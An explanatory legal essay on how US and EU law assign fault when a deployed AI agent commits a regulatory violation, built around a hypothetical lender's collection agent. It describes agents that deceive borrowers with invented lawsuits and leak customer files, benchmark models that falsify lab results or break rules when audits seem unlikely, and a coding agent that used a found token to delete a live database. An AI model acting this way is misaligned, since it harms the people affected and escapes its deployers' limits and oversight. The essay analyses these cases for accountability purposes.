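# Who bears legal fault when a deployed AI agent commits a regulatory violation

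## What is at issue when an AI agent breaks a rule?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records, without a person approving each step. Companies now give agents regulated work, such as debt collection and hiring, and some of those agents will break the law. No court can convict or fine an agent, so the fault falls on a company or person connected to it, or on nobody. Who is at fault depends on which rule the agent broke, who controlled what, and what people knew. A regulatory violation here means a breach of a public rule that an agency or prosecutor enforces. Claims for damages by the people harmed follow a partly separate body of law.

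### What an agent does that ordinary software does not

In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the response to each input in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this to a vending machine, where a coin and a button produce a drink. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, as a spam filter does from sorted mail, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict its response to a new input. An investigator may therefore find no line of code that caused the violation. In 2024, New York City launched a chatbot to advise people on running a business. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts that the chatbot told owners they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written.

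A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody relies on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes an agent as a model that generates the plan, instructions in ordinary language, a memory, and tools that let the agent write to a database or make a payment. Controls and logs surround these parts. The guidance also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it works out its own route to the goal. Somebody chose both settings, and those choices limit what the agent can do wrong. For example, an agent with no means of sending files out of the company cannot leak them, and an agent that needs sign-off on every letter can send a false one only if a person approves it.

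### The three companies around it

The developer trains the underlying AI model. It chooses the training data and the behavior that training rewards, and it seldom learns what a particular business does with the model. The vendor builds and sells the agent product, usually on someone else's model. It writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and supplies any guardrails. The deployer uses the agent in its own business. It sets the target, gives the agent access to its data, grants permissions and decides who supervises. Supply chains can be longer (IMDA lists platform and tool providers separately), and one company can hold several of these roles. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name, which can be any of the three.

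*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent came from the vendor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model developed by Anthropic. When it hit a credential problem, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The deletion depended on something from each of the three companies: Anthropic's model, which generated the plan; Cursor's product, which carried it out; and a PocketOS file, readable by the agent, that contained the token.

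None of the three parties can see the whole system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and described business agents as a joint product, because the vendor cannot anticipate every use and the deployer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Nearly all the agents ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The survey relied on public documents and left out specialized products, so a vendor of lending software may well test more than these numbers suggest, though it would still be testing without seeing its customer's data and permissions.

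### A lender's agent

Suppose a nonbank lender has customers in the United States and the European Union. It buys an agent from a vendor, who built it on a developer's model. The agent re-scores borrowers who have fallen behind and negotiates repayment with them by message. The lender gives the agent its customer files, the ability to send email, and a target for the share of overdue money recovered. After some weeks, the agent begins falsely telling borrowers that court action against them has started. Messages with this claim bring in more money, and the agent's memory records which messages worked, so it sends more of them. It also sends customer files to an outside recipient who has no right to them. Nobody at the lender, the vendor, or the developer instructed it to do either.

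Most of this scenario resembles current practice. FF News' *Loan Servicing Enters the AI Agent Era* (2026) reported in March that Chaseit.ai, which supplies voice agents for loan servicing, was scaling toward 30,000 calls a day. At that volume, a false statement in one call out of a hundred comes to 300 a day. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a negotiating agent trained to improve both long-term recovery and the borrower's experience of the conversation. One of the paper's sample dialogues includes the warning that "non-repayment carries legal consequences". A collector can often say that lawfully, but a small change in wording could turn it into a false claim that a case has already been filed.

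Experiments also support the claim that an agent can break a rule without being ordered to. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested twelve models on 40 simulated jobs in which an honest worker would miss the performance target. When the prompt only stated the target and its stakes, the models crossed legal, ethical or safety limits in 0 to 56.4 percent of runs, depending on the model. In a second version, the prompt demanded the result outright. One agent in that version had to invite fifty eligible patients to a clinical trial, found only thirty, and overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they passed the screen. The researchers deliberately built loopholes into the jobs and warn against reading the figures as accident rates in real use. Moving to a newer model did not reliably reduce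 violations, since the rate fell in five product families and rose in four between one generation and the next.

Writing the law into an AI agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent follows it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job and an environmental regulation to follow. Compliant suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across the conditions they tried, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when given a plain command, but only 34 percent of the time when also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

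### Four kinds of rule

Legal rules differ in the mental state an enforcer must prove before anyone is liable. Some require knowledge, recklessness or intent, which lawyers call scienter, but many regulatory rules do not.

| Mental state required | What the enforcer has to show | A rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | The breach itself, whatever care anyone took | The US ban on deceptive practices |
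| Negligence | A failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken | Fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Knowledge or recklessness | Awareness of the facts, or conscious disregard of a serious risk | US civil penalties for breaking a consumer protection rule |
| Intent | A purpose to bring about the forbidden result | US wire fraud |

The false messages to American borrowers would be judged under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The official text on govinfo outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and mentions no mental state. The section exempts banks, so this example uses a non-bank lender. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has to show that a message was likely to mislead a reasonable borrower on a point that mattered, and a message about a fictitious lawsuit surely qualifies.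 Good intentions and months of testing are no defense, so the lender could dispute only whether the message counts as its own practice.

The leak of European customers' files requires a different inquiry. The GDPR obliges the company that decides why and how to use personal data to keep it secure and to disclose it only on a lawful ground. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The investigator therefore examines the weeks before launch, asking whether the agent needed both the complete files and an unrestricted email tool, and whether anyone tried it on dummy records first. The permissions the deployer granted, its supervision of the agent and the vendor's guardrails are all evidence here, though they were irrelevant to whether a borrower had been deceived.

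Timing matters when a penalty depends on what the lender knew. If one of the FTC's specific rules also covers the false messages, the agency can seek a civil penalty. The statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, then requires "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the act is deceptive and that the rule prohibits it. Implied knowledge is close to negligence, since the surrounding facts can prove it without a confession. On the agent's first day of false messages, no employee of the lender has read one. In the fourth week, a team leader reads complaints from borrowers who called the courthouse and found no case, but leaves the agent running. This increases the lender's exposure to a penalty, even though the messages are the same.

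Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent over interstate or foreign wires, email included, with intent to defraud. The agent's messages look like such a scheme because they contained a lie and brought in money, but no one at the lender, the vendor or the developer intended to defraud anyone. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, concludes that the unpredictability of these systems arguably shields their developers wherever the law requires knowing or willful conduct. The nearest precedent is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Criminal fault can fall on the person most closely involved in operating the machine, and in the lender's case there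 may be no such person.

For the same message, a breach of Section 5 is close to certain, a civil penalty depends on who read what and when, and a fraud conviction looks remote. The violations that are easier to establish also carry lighter sanctions. A first breach of Section 5 on its own brings an order to stop and no civil penalty, whereas wire fraud carries up to twenty years in prison for an individual. Zweifel-Keegan drew a similar contrast in *A view from DC* in October 2026, writing that consumer protection law extends to the actions of autonomous agents but criminal hacking statutes may not.

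### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning an individual or entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace this requirement through American federal law. The rules of civil procedure treat the capacity to be sued as a threshold question, and the federal code's general definition of "person" lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not software. The law treats an AI system as property. It can perform the outward act of an offense, such as entering a protected computer, but it has no guilty mind. The GDPR likewise places its duties on people, companies and public bodies.

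Courts regularly fine corporations, which also have no mind or body. They can do so because legislatures made the corporation a legal person and let it own property. An AI agent owns nothing, so it has nothing to pay a fine with, and switching it off would be a loss to the lender that paid for it.

The law can attach consequences to an act even when the actor is property rather than a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang point to Rome, where a slave could not be a party to a lawsuit but could trade with a fund that the master had set aside. The master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise liable up to the value of the fund. In modern American law, the doctrine of respondeat superior makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.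 Brinsa reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat agents as independent actors.

### Penalties and damages

A regulatory penalty punishes a breach and discourages further ones. An agency or prosecutor brings the case, and the money normally goes to the state. Damages compensate an injured person for a loss. That person usually sues, has to prove the loss and its cause, and keeps what the court awards. Much of the legal writing on AI agents concerns damages. Herbosch, for example, argues that existing law on accidents and defective products can handle agents with modest changes. That conclusion does not carry over to penalties, because the same facts can justify one without the other. A borrower who reads the false message and pays nothing has probably lost nothing, but the message was still deceptive.

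Penalties and damages can also differ in amount. The maximum US civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule exceeds $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each of ten thousand false messages as one violation, the maximum would exceed $500 million, however little the borrowers lost. Judges consider culpability and ability to pay when they set the actual penalty, so it would be far lower. Some public actions do resemble damages claims. A neighboring section of the same statute, also on govinfo, lets the FTC sue over rule violations for consumer refunds and compensation, but not punitive damages. Under the GDPR, an authority can fine the lender while the customers whose files leaked claim compensation separately.

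### What any allocation of fault has to settle

Liability under a strict rule depends almost entirely on whose act broke it. Here, the lender's name was on the message, the vendor's product sent it, and the developer's model wrote it.

One issue is whose knowledge counts. Okamoto and colleagues recorded more than 6,000 violations, and in 96 percent of them the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it then broke. Such reasoning could sit in the lender's logs for weeks before any employee opens them. The vendor may know of similar trouble at another customer, and the developer may have seen the tendency in its own tests.

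The company may have tested the agent, trained the supervisors and stopped the messages within an hour of the first complaint. Depending on the rule, these steps could defeat the charge, reduce the penalty or make no difference.

Another issue is who finally pays the fine. Where the law allows it, the fined company may pass the cost to its vendor by contract or to an insurer. The company that decides how thoroughly to test the agent may then not be the one that loses money when the agent breaks a rule.

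## When does US law hold the deploying company responsible for what its agent did?

A US regulator that wants to penalize the lender for its agent's conduct has several possible arguments. It can treat the false message as the lender's own statement, whatever tool composed it. It can ask a court to treat the agent like an employee. Or it can set the message aside and charge the lender with failing to control its systems. The lender's testing is relevant to whether it broke the law only under that last charge.

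### The message as the lender's own statement

A charge under Section 5 requires no mental state, so the lender can argue only that the message was not its own. That argument is weak because the lender chose to send collection messages through the agent, the messages carried its name, and it received the money they brought in. Corporations have always communicated with the public through clerks, printed forms, recorded calls and mailing software, and the FTC does not have to show that a manager approved the wording.

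Courts have attributed statements to a seller even when an independent business made them. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a man sold a course on trading in private mortgages, and his outside telemarketers exaggerated what customers could earn. A federal appeals court held him liable because the telemarketers had at least apparent authority, meaning that customers could reasonably believe they spoke for him. A borrower who gets a message from the lender's address can also reasonably believe that the sender speaks for the lender, so it should not matter whether the agent runs on the lender's computers or the vendor's.

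Software that moves money by itself has already led to a deception case. Hello Digit sold an app whose algorithm decided how much money to transfer from customers' checking accounts into savings. The company promised that the transfers would not cause overdrafts, but they did. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, fined it $2.7 million. The precedent is imperfect because people at Hello Digit wrote the promise that the algorithm made false, whereas the lender's agent wrote the false statement itself. That difference should not help the lender under a rule that doesn't require proof of a mental state.

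The lender has a better argument if an outsider caused the message. If a thief breaks into its mail system and writes to borrowers, the lender has not made the statement. An agent that reads incoming mail creates an intermediate case, because someone could hide an instruction in an email that gets the lender's own agent to send an outsider's false statement. The FTC might answer that the lender should not have deployed an agent so open to manipulation, but that is a complaint about the lender's security rather than its honesty.

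### The FTC chair's position

On September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, he added that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that to survive scrutiny under Section 5, companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task and with what permissions and limits. That seems too hopeful for a deception charge, since a complete log would prove that the lender's agent sent the false messages. Logs would help more against a charge that the lender was careless.

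Ferguson's description fits some incidents better than others. A coding agent broke PocketOS's explicit safety rules when it deleted the company's live database, but Brinsa points out that it stayed within the access it had. Similarly, the lender told its agent to recover money and gave it an email tool, but nobody told it to invent lawsuits. Holding the lender responsible therefore requires extending a company's responsibility from what it told its tool to do to what it equipped the tool to do. Section 5 does not depend on that extension, but rules that require intent may.

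The remarks describe how the chair wants to enforce the law, but no rule, statute or court holding backs them. They were also aimed mainly at developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports his suggestion that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson had told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology. A lender can use these statements to predict what the FTC would plead, but a judge would not have to agree with the agency.

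The FTC's current inquiry also concerns developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and a senior official disclosed it on September 30. The FTC also wants evidence from METR, a research group that investigated some of the developers' security incidents. The official said the inquiry became more urgent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

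On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). In the latest reported step, on October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). None of these steps is an accusation. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering whether the companies misdescribed their own safety. A lawsuit on that question would be an ordinary deception case about statements people wrote, and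 it could end without a ruling on who is legally responsible for an agent's acts.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Much of the doubt comes from the hacking statutes. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, agreed in Senate testimony that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but he thought these statutes were poorly equipped to impose liability for those actions, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally. The false messages to borrowers do not raise this difficulty.

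### Treating the agent like an employee

When a rule requires fault, US courts usually identify an employee who was at fault and attribute that fault to the company. This doctrine, respondeat superior, began in private suits for damages. The Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid sugar shippers rebates that a federal statute prohibited, and the same statute treated the acts of a railroad's employees as the railroad's own. The railroad argued that Congress could not punish it, and thereby its innocent shareholders, for an employee's crime. The Court disagreed, reasoning that corporations conducted most of the country's business and that immunity would leave the government with no effective way to stop the abuse.

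Lower courts have since applied the principle to federal crimes generally, including those whose statutes do not mention it. Under their test, a company is liable for what an agent does within the scope of employment if the agent meant at least partly to benefit the company. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning, a person who acts on another's behalf.

Scope of employment is the easiest element to apply to software, at least for the false messages. Courts treat an unlawful way of doing assigned work as within scope, even if the employer had forbidden it, and the lender had assigned its agent to write to borrowers. The leak of customer files is harder because, with a human employee, a court would ask whether he had left the employer's business to pursue his own, for instance by selling the files. Software has no business of its own. A court could treat everything the agent's permissions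 allowed as within scope, which would cover both the leak and the PocketOS deletion, or it could limit scope to the assigned task.

The benefit element concerns motive, and an agent has none in the ordinary sense. A court might use the agent's recovery target instead, since the agent repeated the false claims because they brought in more money. The leak served neither that target nor any other purpose of the lender. A court that took this approach would hold the lender vicariously liable for the false claims but perhaps not for the leak, though the customers might well consider the leak worse.

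A court would have to accept that software can be an agent before it reached either element. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes US common law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. The comment treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument, even if neither designer nor user anticipated it.

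Classifying the agent as a tool helps the FTC under Section 5, because the lender is responsible for statements it makes with a tool. The classification makes a case harder when a rule requires fault. An employer is liable if its delivery driver carelessly injures someone, but if the van's brakes fail, nobody has been careless unless someone neglected the brakes. An AI agent is legally closer to the brakes, so a prosecutor who needs a wrongdoer inside the lender cannot point to the agent.

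*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that courts should treat an algorithm's conduct as the conduct of the corporation that runs it. Diamantis reasons that the law treats employees' acts as the corporation's because the corporation controls and benefits from their conduct and is best placed to correct them, and that the same is true of its algorithms. Existing corporate liability law would then apply without making the algorithm a legal person. He illustrates the gap in current law with the case of Wanda Holbrook, a worker crushed by an assembly robot at a car plant in 2015. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not directly allege that one of them had killed her, so he had to find an earlier careless act that led indirectly to her death. An agency trying to prove fault behind an AI agent's violation would similarly have to look for an earlier careless act.

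Diamantis had in mind corporations that both design and run their algorithms, but control of the lender's agent is divided. The lender can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, the vendor can rewrite its standing instructions, and only the developer can retrain the model. All three earn money from it. The lender still seems to fit a test of control and benefit best, because it collects the recovered debts and can stop the messages at once, but the vendor might also meet that test.

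Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing law already supplies most of what is needed. They describe AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct courts can attribute to human principals through agency law, respondeat superior and the rules on corporate responsibility. They note that the law routinely binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. They also point out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, and the federal E-SIGN Act both provide for contracts that "electronic agents" form without human review, and that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent.

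The contract example gives them only limited support, because legislatures wrote those statutes for contracts and Congress has passed no general equivalent for regulatory offenses. Enforcing a contract against a company is also milder than punishing it. Gervais and Nay accept part of this, since they expect regulators to struggle with harm from autonomous systems under criminal law unless strict liability replaces the culpability requirement. Their proposal and Diamantis's are both plausible extensions of the law, but a prosecutor could not cite either as a rule that courts must apply.

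A prosecutor would do better to look for a human employee. The team leader who read borrowers' complaints in the fourth week and left the agent running was doing the job the lender had assigned, and may have wanted the collections to continue. If the decision to leave the agent on satisfied the elements of an offense, the lender would be liable under *New York Central*, and the prosecutor would need no theory about software. Whether the team leader or the company knew enough for that is a separate question. This argument would not work for the first day of false messages, because no employee had read one yet.

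### Failing to control the system

Some rules require a company to have adequate controls over its systems, and the company breaks them by lacking those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought the best-known American case over runaway software under such a rule. It charged Knight Capital, a brokerage whose automated router sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, under the market access rule. That rule requires brokers with access to the exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks, including controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits.

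The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update in late July 2012. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using years earlier. When trading opened on August 1, incoming orders activated that function. It could no longer recognize when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. Within about 45 minutes, the router had sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million.

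Simple precautions were missing at almost every stage:

- No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation.
- Knight had moved part of the old function's code in 2005 and had not retested it afterward.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.
- No control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.
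- The firm's risk-monitoring tool had no link to order entry, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes, so trading did not stop when Knight passed its capital limits.

As losses mounted, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, includes the lesson that a broker needs controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

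The rule placed the duty on Knight itself, and Knight breached it by lacking the required controls, so the SEC never had to decide whether the router acted on Knight's behalf or what anyone intended. The breach existed before the first bad order, and the evidence for it concerned people and procedures. The analysis would be the same for an AI agent. An agent's unpredictability is a reason to install limits and a way to shut it down, so it would not excuse a company for lacking them. The enforcer does have to prove more than under a strict rule, because "reasonably designed" is a standard of care, and a broker with sound controls could have an accident without breaking the rule.

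The closest counterpart for the lender is the FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers nonbank lenders. It requires them to limit access to customer information, test or monitor their safeguards regularly, and oversee their service providers. Under that rule, the lender would find it hard to defend giving an agent complete customer files and an unrestricted email tool, even if nothing had leaked. However, the FTC cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation, so the likely result is an order to improve security.

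No comparable federal rule requires the lender to test whether its collection messages are true. The FTC might instead use Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which covers practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2023 the agency used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Outside vendors supplied the technology, but the FTC charged Rite Aid, alleging among other failures that it had not tested the system's accuracy before putting it into stores. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The same theory could apply to a lender that launched a negotiating agent without checking what it told borrowers, if the FTC could prove substantial injury.

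The lender also differs from Knight because it makes more money when its agent lies, at least until somebody complains or investigates. Knight's own loss was 38 times its penalty, so the firm had ample reason to prevent another failure even if the SEC had done nothing.

### What California's AB 316 removes

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They keep every other defense under Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else shares the fault. The lender could therefore blame the vendor's guardrails, or argue that no reasonable lender would have foreseen the lies.

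A company that calls its agent's conduct unforeseeable comes close to making the argument the statute prohibits, that the agent acted autonomously. But the company has to support its claim with evidence, which is getting harder to find. In experiments published by Li and colleagues, models broke rules to reach a performance target. A lender that gave its agent a recovery target would have to explain why it expected the agent to behave differently.

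AB 316 creates no new liability, so a plaintiff must still prove a breach of an existing duty. It also has limited effect on public enforcement. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes it as a limit on "civil defendants", which leaves out criminal prosecutions. Whether it covers a civil suit by the state is less certain, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, who would be the state rather than the borrower. In an FTC case, federal law determines the defenses, and Section 5 never allowed the defense that AB 316 bars. For the lender, AB 316 mainly makes private damages claims harder to resist.

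### Whom US authorities have charged

The recent case closest to the lender's is from Massachusetts, where the attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide on applications. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects, that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that rejected applicants received inaccurate reasons. The state relied on consumer protection and fair lending law, and treated the models' decisions as Earnest's own. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the state's theory.

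Antitrust enforcers have also sued companies for how they used a vendor's software. In January 2025 the Justice Department added six large landlords to its lawsuit against RealPage, whose program recommends apartment rents. The department alleged that the landlords had shared confidential data with one another, partly through the software, and used it to align their prices. That theory depends on an agreement between people, so it would not extend to software that began coordinating prices without their knowledge.

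In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Curi reports that they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI both developed the chatbot and offered it to the public, so the attorneys general do not have to separate a developer's fault from a deployer's.

In each of these cases the authorities could point to a human decision, such as skipping a test, sharing data or advertising a product as safe. They would have fewer such decisions to point to in a case against the lender for the agent's first day of false messages. The Milwaukee Sun calls the FTC's investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, and the companies it names are developers. The FTC could probably still get an order against the lender under Section 5, because it would need only the messages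 and the lender's name on them.

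## Can a company know or intend what only its AI agent knew?

A civil penalty against the lender requires knowledge, and a wire fraud conviction requires intent. Courts usually look for an employee who had the required mental state, but when an AI agent acted, there may be none. The false statement and the information that shows it to be false can both be in the agent's data and in the text it generates while choosing its next step. An agent "knows" a fact only in that sense, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to treat the company as knowing it.

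### Adding up what employees know

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know, even if no single employee knew enough to recognize a violation. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 within fifteen days. Willfully failing to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch 31 times and handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total in a single cash payment, always more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

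The bank argued, among other things, that the omissions were accidents or mistakes. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, as well as two former head tellers accused of helping the bank break the law.

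On appeal, the bank objected that the instruction let jurors convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the convictions. It reasoned that companies divide their duties into small components, and the employees who handle one component may know nothing about the next. In the court's view, a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what those employees know, and the company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single person had all the information and could see what it meant.

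The judge treated intent separately. Jurors could find that the bank had acted willfully if an employee willfully failed to file a report, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge its indifference, they were to consider whether the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings. The prosecution had evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookie who split his checks to avoid the reports. Given this testimony, the government may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. But the jury acquitted that same head teller, so it may have convicted the bank for its indifference.

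### Courts that resisted pooling

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply the collective knowledge doctrine to the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false bills to the government. The company, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it also worked for businesses with a stake in that recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury awarded the government nearly $2 million, which the judge tripled, plus $577,500 in penalties.

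The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the verdict. Congress had defined knowledge in the Act to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but had chosen not to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. Under a pooling instruction, a jury could hold SAIC liable because two departments had failed to talk to each other, even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Under the ruling, the government could still try to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false.

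The same court has been even more skeptical about intent. In 1996 it held that several employees' negligent acts do not add up to a wrongful corporate intent, and in a 2009 tobacco case it said it was "dubious" of the theory of collective intent. It distinguished *Bank of New England* partly on the ground that intent in that case had depended on specific employees. That reading overlooks the instruction on organizational indifference, which did not require jurors to identify any particular employee.

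The Sixth Circuit took a middle course in a 2014 shareholder suit against Omnicare, a pharmacy company. Securities fraud requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, and the court had to decide whose state of mind counted as Omnicare's. It was concerned, according to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation*, that a company could be liable because of what a low-level employee abroad happened to know. Securities Law Alert's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a "Middle Ground" Formulation* (2014) sets out the court's answer, which counts three groups of people:

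- whoever made the false statement;
- anyone who authorized it, supplied information for it, or prepared, reviewed or approved it beforehand;
- senior managers and directors who ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded it afterward.

Two years later the court applied this test to General Cable, a manufacturer whose Brazilian business had suffered thefts and accounting errors. Lane Powell's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal on Scienter Grounds* (2016) explains that the court was willing to attribute a division head's knowledge of the problems to the company. It would not attribute his culpable state of mind, because the shareholders had not alleged that he drafted, reviewed or approved the company's erroneous statements.

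The Omnicare test fits an AI agent badly. No person wrote or reviewed the lender's false messages before they went out, and whoever authorized the agent to write to borrowers did not know what it would write. The company's knowledge would therefore have to come from a senior manager who learned of the messages and tolerated them, and the team leader who read the complaints in the fourth week is probably too junior to count. The test governs securities fraud, so a court hearing an FTC case would not have to use it, but the lender's lawyers would cite it.

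### Where the lender's warning signs are

To know that the messages are false, someone has to combine two facts: the agent is telling borrowers that court action has started, and the lender has filed no such cases. The lender's legal department knows which cases the lender has filed. Whether the lender also knows what the agent has been writing depends on where that information is.

Suppose first that the relevant facts are spread among employees who have not spoken to each other. A customer service worker has taken calls from borrowers frightened about a lawsuit, a lawyer knows that the lender has sued none of them, and a compliance officer knows that an FTC rule prohibits false threats of this kind. Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, the lender knows that it is breaking the rule. The precedent fits unusually well because the civil penalty statute requires knowledge that the rule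 prohibits the act, and the judge in that case told jurors they could pool employees' knowledge of a legal requirement.

The FTC may not need the doctrine of pooling employees' knowledge, since the statute also accepts implied knowledge and many complaints are good evidence of it. In a court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the agency would do better to argue implied knowledge than to ask for a pooling instruction. Pooling fails for wire fraud because that crime requires a purpose to cheat, and combining the knowledge of three employees who each know one innocent fact does not create that purpose.

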